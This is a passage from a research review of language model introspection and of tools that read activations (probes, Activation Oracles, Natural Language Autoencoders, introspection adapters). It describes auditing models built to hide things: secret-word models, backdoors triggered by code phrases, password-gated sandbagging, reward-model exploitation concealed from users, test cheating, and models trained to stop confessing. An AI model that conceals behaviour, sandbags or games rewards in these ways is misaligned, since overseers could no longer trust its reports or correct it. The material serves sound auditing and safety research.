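The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "no" and is active by default. The second consists of hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, each sensitive to disturbances in certain directions. An injection activates some of these, and they suppress the gates. If the suppression is strong enough, the model can answer "yes". This resembles the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppresses a default refusal.

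To test this account, Macar and colleagues reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept, then let the model name the concept. It still named the right one 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% without the reset. Naming therefore relies largely on other parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

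In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection both when added and when subtracted. The circuit therefore can't be a plain push towards "yes", because reversing the vector should then have prevented detection. But it still looks like an elaborate version of Singh and colleagues' one-line threshold rule. It adds up many weak signs of a disturbance, and the account doesn't require the model to represent its state before the disturbance.

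The ability depends on training. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from every stage of training, the false alarms disappeared only after preference training. This method raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse reply to the same prompt. Further training on the better replies alone did not eliminate the false alarms.

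The same training may also hide some of the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A vector trained on 400 concepts raised detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects.

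### Finding the place of an injection

Because a "yes" is unreliable, several groups now ask models where the injection is. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled words and planted a concept on one of the words or on none. The models had to answer with a label or "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the models couldn't learn anything from their own text and no judge was needed. The table gives averages over six sets of labels.

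| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. The scores are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials. Accuracy also varied with the labels. When the digits were in shuffled order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

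Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%.

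Macar and colleagues had found that attention contributed little after the injection. The difference probably comes from the task. When the vector is added to a single earlier word, attention has to carry the information to where the model answers.

### Present inside but not reported

A right answer about location could still be easy to produce. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how easy by comparing answers from OLMo 3 32B, at different points in its training, with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The researchers planted vectors in one of nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

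Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. Still, the activations contained the information long before the model could report it.

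The probe scored 37.2% even in a network with random weights, so some of what it detects was there before any training. An injection changes later activations, and a classifier can learn to detect those changes. Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating an injection doesn't imply a broader ability to inspect one's own computation, although the probe doesn't show which information the model itself relies on.

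Their results also show that a single setting can be misleading. The 89.6% is for vectors planted at the first layer, but at layer 6, with the same strength, the released model scored 37.7%.

### Training a small model to report injections

If the information is present but the model doesn't report it, training might teach it to do so. Hahami and colleagues planted a vector in one of ten sentences and fine-tuned Llama models to identify the sentence, varying the layer, strength and concept during training. They then tested the models on the same task and on one they had not been trained for, in which they had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over many layers and strengths.

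| Model | Locating, before | Locating, after | Comparing, before | Comparing, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 48.1 |

With training, the 1-billion-parameter model went from guessing to locating most injections, while its score on general exam questions fell by only about two points. Surprisingly, it ended up well ahead of the larger models. Those models had already reached 100% at their best combination of layer and strength, so training seems to have widened the range of settings that work for them.

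The training transfers only partially, at best, to comparing strengths. Hahami and colleagues highlight a rise from 30.2% to 52.2% in the smallest model, for a variant that also learned to name the concept. Guessing would give 50%, so even this variant barely beat chance on average, but at its best setting it scored 100%, up from 49.9% before training.

Training the smallest model on random vectors instead of concepts raised its score for locating injections to only 14.9%. Always planting the vector at the same layer raised it to 28.2%. What the model learned therefore depends on the kind of disturbance used in training. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity.

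### When the question changes the state

In ordinary use, people ask a model how it is doing without planting a vector in its activations, and companies have asked models to rate their own states as part of welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with the models' activations. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 conversations each, and after every reply they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. For each state, they also used a probe, a direction in the activations that separates, for example, happy from sad replies.

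The probe's reading before the question explained little of the variation in the ratings, only 2.0% where the two were clearly related. A reading taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%. A reading at the same point after an ordinary message was about as uninformative as the one before the question, so the position in the text doesn't account for the difference.

Asking the question shifted the reading, typically by 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. A rating is therefore poor evidence of the model's state during the conversation, because the model computes the rating from activations that the question has already changed.

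When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, so a rating for "interested" may reflect something else. Larger models did no better.

Asking a model how sure it is of a fact raises a similar problem. The question doesn't change the weights, but it helps produce the activations that the answer comes from.

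### From planted concepts to stored facts

All these tests concern momentary activations. Planting "bread" doesn't change what a model has stored about bread, and noticing the injection doesn't require looking any of it up. The experiments show that a disturbance inside the network can affect a report by an internal route. Recalling a fact also produces activations, such as the features for familiar and unknown names in Gemma, so a model could use a similar route to report whether recall is working. Such a report would cover only the recall in progress, not facts the prompt hasn't triggered.

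A model's description of where a change took place is also unreliable. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they might have fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had only planted a vector in its activations. With the explanatory document in the prompt, Qwen distinguished trials with an injection from those without one 84% of the time under the false description and 70% under the true one. Under the false description, a "yes" accurately signalled that something had happened but was wrong about the weights.

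Missing facts are even harder to detect. An injection adds a pattern that the evidence carriers in Gemma can respond to. Deleting Marie Curie's birthplace from a model's weights would add no such pattern, and the activations would not change until a prompt brought her up. The model would then have to detect the absence of something it used to compute, with no record of what that was.

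## Readers that translate activations into words

In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, a simple probe located planted vectors long before the model could report them. Reading a model's activations can therefore reveal more than asking the model. But a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. Several groups have instead trained language models to read activations, so that a user can ask about them in ordinary words. The reader is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, the model that supplies the activations, because a copy can already process vectors of the same length and kind.

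### From LatentQA to Activation Oracles

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, inserted an activation into the computation of a model not trained for the task and prompted the model to describe it. Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers know the right answer in advance because they give the target model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They save activations from the conversation and train the reader to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

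Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training. The prompt for their reader, the oracle, gives the layer the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens, one per activation, and then the question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each saved vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

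The formula rescales the saved vector to the length of $h_i$, so vectors from any layer have a similar strength. The oracle's attention can then use them like information from any other token. LatentQA had replaced the reader's activations at the first layer, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the activations grew too large during training.

The oracle learns from three kinds of task:

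- questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text behind the activations, which needs no labels and so works with any text.

The full set has about a million examples. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

### Reading models with something to hide

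Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to conceal something, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a test in which Llama 3.3 70B follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

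The fourth test used models fine-tuned on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. The oracle was given the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. An auditing agent given the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, a score that meant identifying the kind of advice without detecting that anything was wrong with the model. An existing method, which needed tuning for the task, did equally well.

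Varied training data helped. The oracle trained on all three kinds of task did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Each added task also added examples, so Karvonen and colleagues separated variety from quantity by comparing two Qwen oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The one whose examples included the prediction task did better on most measures, even though it was trained on fewer questions and answers.

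PersonaQA is the test most relevant to stored facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. Maria Silva, for instance, might like pizza and the board game mancala. The target model then processed only the words "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food from the activations. Oracles got about 14% of such questions right with the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. The figure was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, but the extra training data made no clear difference for that model.

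The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of the questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the targets could recall. One possible reason is that "My name is Maria Silva" doesn't require the target to recall any attribute, so the target may never have carried out the extraction step that Geva and colleagues observed.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses two common complaints, that oracles invent details and that they give answers too vague to check. The largest single improvement came from better training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and three smaller changes, the score on the paper's benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

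Checking whether repeated attempts agree is a simple way to filter out wrong answers. On the Taboo test, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold.

### Whose knowledge does the reader report?

A reader can answer some questions from its own knowledge. If an activation reveals that the text was about the United States, the reader can name the dollar without finding it in the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a LatentQA reader with an ordinary model that saw the text and the question but no activations. Across six kinds of fact, both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model averaged 68% and the reader 61%.

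Li and colleagues also introduced PersonaQA, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted. In their hardest version, with invented names and attributes, the reader got nothing right. They then did the reverse, teaching the facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have found nothing in the target's activations, but this one gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but it can hardly explain a rate of 45%.

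Karvonen and colleagues' 14% result is stronger evidence because their oracle had never learned the facts. It is nearly impossible to find a reader that hasn't learned well-known facts. If someone deleted Marie Curie's birthplace from a model and then read its activations with a reader made from the original model, the activations would still show that the text was about Curie, and the reader could supply "Warsaw" from its own weights.

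### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Training on questions requires knowing the answers, which limits it to things researchers can plant or label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which need no such labels. An NLA consists of two copies of the target model, trained together. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from the description alone. It consists of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned final step that outputs a vector.

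If $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector, both copies train to reduce the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a smaller error earns a higher reward. To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the error with $V$, the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The share of $V$ that the NLA removes is called the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

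$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs came to produce garbled strings while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where a text breaks off. This fine-tuning brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training, which penalized drifting too far from that starting point, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

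Since nobody asks the verbalizer a question, its descriptions can include things that nobody suspected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and well before the model replied in Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

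### Editing a description and watching the model

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should provide a way to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line normally ended in "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation at the line break, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

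The added vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would earn a penalty instead. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed only what the description said about the reward, so that part seems to match something the model used in choosing a number. But the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers tried it through the public version of the model.

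Both experiments support particular parts of particular descriptions. They don't show that the other sentences in those descriptions were true.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent audit a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained on documents about a fictional study. According to the study, the models that score AI answers during training have certain preferences, such as recipes with chocolate. The target had learned to exploit these supposed preferences and to hide this. To succeed, the agent had to trace the target's odd habits to this common cause.

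Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agent, without access to the target's training data, succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

This success may not come entirely from reading activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its own weights already encoded the fictional study. The activation may have contained the motive, or it may only have triggered information already in the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out the target's latent knowledge, which is compatible with either explanation. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it determines whether the description reports what was in the activation.

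The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLA descriptions suggested such suspicion on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these rates against what the model actually represents, but they tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, so they are more useful for comparing situations than as absolute figures.

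### Good reconstruction with false sentences

The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical record that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

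Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one test of an NLA for Qwen, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions from all four NLAs still carried a lot of information, because another model could use a description alone to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

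Some of the statements counted in the 76 to 93% may be accurate about the model even though the text doesn't support them. For example, a model may expect a word that the text never contains, and a description may mention that word. But such expectations can't explain two different names for the same singer.

Both results are possible because, under this objective, a description affects the error only through the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. If replacing a true detail with a false one leaves that vector unchanged, the error stays the same. The false detail may even reduce the error, because naming the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor towards the right dynasty. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation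 does.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Reconstruction was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected it when changed. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed most cases in a control where the information was known to be present. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, while hiding its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the description's gist.

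In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor had learned to interpret it correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of this in the Claude NLAs, where translating a description into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show this with vectors of length one, which is how NLAs represent activations. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error is

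$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the expected error without a description is 2. A true description of "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit for the description, even though it is true and useful.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward to account for the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three models, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73% while keeping most of the useful information. With the original reward, unsupported claims and writing errors had increased as reconstruction improved. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Neither study found that more training helped.

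NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### An oracle that learns not to read

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found that readers trained on a particular model were worse at finding that model's secrets than readers not trained on it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. The table shows how often different oracles named the exact word for copies trained only on the game and willing to give hints.

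| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named |
| --- | --- |
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle for "leaf" was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a copy that hid both words. A probe could detect the secret word in the oracle's later activations, so the information had reached the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely again.

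A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in nearly all the activations the oracle trained on, while the correct answers had nothing to do with leaves. The effect was smaller in copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the study covers one model and five words. Still, the effect is a problem for anyone who has no earlier version of the model to train a reader on.

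A reader trained on a model can also examine fine-tuned versions of that model if the original is available. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between each Taboo model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

### Does a model explain itself better than others do?

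A reader that is a copy of its target may have an advantage that no other model could have. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with fine-tuned explainers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In the first task, the explainer receives a feature from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and describes the kind of text that activates it. The researchers trained the explainers on such features and tested them on new features and on ordinary activations. The table shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference labels, and how well the descriptions of ordinary activations predicted where similar activations occur. Both scores are out of 100.

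| Explainer | Features | Ordinary activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat the much larger Llama and the unrelated Qwen, but its close relatives did about as well. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The result for the 70B model supports this. That model needed an extra step to convert the target's vectors to its own format, and it scored only 12.6 on ordinary activations before the researchers trained that step to align the two models' activations.

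Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how interventions would affect Qwen's answers. In one task, they replaced part of the activations for a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from the same prompt about Rome. Qwen predicted the outcome exactly 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. In the other, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored below 10% on both tasks. Neither task included a near-copy for comparison, so similarity could explain Qwen's lead here as well.

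Even if similarity is the whole explanation, training a reader takes much less labelled data when it is made from the target model or a closely related one. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final scores in describing its own features and activations, while Qwen reached 24 to 66%.

### Self-knowledge or an instrument?

A reader's description can depend causally on the target's state, which is part of what introspection requires. But the target doesn't produce the description. Its weights stay frozen, and it receives the description only if someone puts it in a prompt. The Taboo models are the clearest example, because the oracle can output a word that they don't reveal. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even their self-explaining models don't strictly explain themselves, because fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target.

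A reader is more accurately described as an instrument that happens to be made from the same model. A developer could build one into a chatbot, so that the reply to "What are you thinking about?" came from a reader of the chatbot's activations. The combined system would then have a real route from its internal state to its reports, but the reports would include details the reader invented and omit whatever it failed to detect.

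Such a system still couldn't search its stored facts, because the reader sees only what the current input has activated. If a description written while the model processes a weather report doesn't mention Warsaw, that is no evidence that the weights lack Marie Curie's birthplace. Some effects of fine-tuning are easier to detect because they are present on almost any input. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, probes could identify a model's secret word even from its replies to unrelated requests. A single fact about one person probably leaves no such trace, so a user would have to mention the person first. To list everything a model knows this way, they would have to mention every subject in turn.

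## Adapters that make a model describe what fine-tuning taught it

An Activation Oracle describes what a particular text has activated, so its user has to choose the text. But someone who downloads a fine-tuned model and wants to know what it learned doesn't know which text would bring that out. Betley and colleagues found that some models can answer a general question such as "What topic were you trained on?" without help, but not reliably. Several groups have therefore trained adapters that make fine-tuned models answer such questions.

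### Training on models with known contents

To train such an adapter, researchers need many fine-tuned models and a correct description of each. Public models rarely come with a description, so researchers choose one, such as "basketball", and fine-tune a copy of the original model to fit it. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with different descriptions, then train a single adapter to work on every copy.

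At each training step, a program takes a copy $M_i$, adds the shared adapter $\phi$ and asks a question $q_i$. The loss depends on the probability that the combined model gives to the correct description $y_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus\phi}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the copy's weights. Training changes only $\phi$. If the question is the same for every copy, its wording can't reveal the answer, so a good answer has to depend on the copy. The researchers test the adapter on copies they kept out of its training.

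If the fine-tuning also used an adapter, each layer that both of them change computes

$$h = W_0x + \Delta W_i\,x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ holds the original weights, $\Delta W_i$ is the update that belongs to copy $i$, and $BA$ is the shared adapter's part. $BA$ never receives $\Delta W_i$ as an input. It only processes the activations $x$, which earlier layers have computed with the update in place. So although the aim is to describe a weight update, the adapter may do this by responding to changed activations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced this method as Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) and left open which of the two it mainly acts on.

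### Hidden topics and news headlines

In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small updates, each teaching a model to bring up a particular topic, but only after a secret phrase. One model answered "Are LLMs smart?" normally, but compared language models to star players on an NBA team when the message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and three more digits. The researchers trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 updates and tested it on the other 100, without giving it the phrase.

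A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they matched the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, while the fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked directly without an adapter. Goel and colleagues also asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had OpenAI's o4-mini guess the topic from the replies. Its guesses scored 1.38. When they added the secret phrase to the 20 questions, this method did about as well as the adapter, so the adapter's main advantage is that an investigator doesn't need to know the phrase.

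The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger that wasn't in its training data, an invisible character placed at random in the message (4.58). But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. They suggest that a model can easily produce a variant of what it does after the trigger, whereas finding the trigger requires running a detector backwards, from its output to the input that sets it off.

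The second experiment is closer to a test of stored facts. Each of 8,860 updates came from training a model on 100 different stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. No story contained the headline in a single sentence, and the adapter had to supply it. On 100 held-out updates with Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.22, better than having the model write a story and o4-mini summarise it.

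Each adapter worked only for its own task. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Before grading, o4-mini converted each answer to the format of the other task, so the answer format doesn't explain the failure. Goel and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the training data. The tasks are also fairly easy, because each model learned a single thing, whose type is given in the question.

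### A wider range of behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) applies the recipe to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to a more varied set of 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
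| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-conscious medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

Training has two stages. The first uses the loss above with general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. The second is preference training, for which the researchers reserve 10% of the behaviours. The adapter describes models with these behaviours, and a language model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10. Each training pair has a description that scored at least 7 and one that scored at least two points lower. The true description can also serve as the better half of a pair, and a description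 of an unrelated behaviour as the worse half. This stage aims to make the adapter prefer accurate reports to plausible inventions, and the adapter gave more correct descriptions after it.

Model size made the most difference. In a separate series with Qwen3 models, the share of replies that correctly described a held-out behaviour rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

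Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but mainly with behaviours like those in training. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the share of correct replies from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from the training categories. On models that other researchers had built using other methods, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

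### AuditBench

Those other models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public test made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it.

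Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewrites. For half of the models, they used a method that also penalises the original confessions, which made those models harder to audit.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigates each model, using ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. It makes ten final guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. In *Introspection Adapters*, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with Activation Oracles, the best earlier tool that looks inside the model.

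The adapter's lead may be much smaller than that. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with a tool that needs no access to the model's internals, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. The tool uses another language model to write many different openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned to withhold information. Most of the tool's advantage came from the models trained on documents, so the adapter may still be the better choice for the others.

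The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. It also transferred to models covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. For seven of nine such models, at least one of five summaries of the adapter's reports listed the true change among the five most likely behaviours.

### Habits without the aim behind them

The researchers also tried the adapter on a Llama model with a hidden motive, a counterpart of the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had audited with Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs). The Llama model had 52 separate habits, all aimed at getting high scores from the models that grade AI answers.

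Across 100 general questions, the model reported having 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a habit that nobody had trained into the model directly. But it never reported aiming for high scores. The NLAs, by contrast, helped more with the aim than with the habits.

A possible reason is that every training example for the adapter pairs a model with a description of what it does, but not why. A model's aim may also be harder for it to describe than its habits, since it can add chocolate to a recipe without representing the reason at that moment.

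### Behaviours that were there from the start

An adapter trained this way learns to report how a fine-tuned copy of a model differs from the original. Most of what people would want to look up, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, is already in the original. *Introspection Adapters* tests this case with two AuditBench behaviours: giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and writing programs that pass their tests by cheating.

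In the usual setup, where the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, the adapter described the two behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies. The researchers then took models that already had one of the behaviours, fine-tuned copies of them, and trained new adapters on the copies. Every copy had the behaviour, but no correct answer in training mentioned it. When applied to the starting models, the new adapters still described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of replies.

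This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to question a model about its original weights. However, the 0% comparison figure comes from the same models without an adapter. Since adapters can make a model describe behaviours it doesn't have, a better comparison would be how often models without these two behaviours describe them when given the new adapters.

### False reports

Nearly every model in the adapter's training set has some unusual behaviour, so the adapter tends to make a model report one even when it has none. *Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that when the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama, many of the model's reports described behaviours from the training set.

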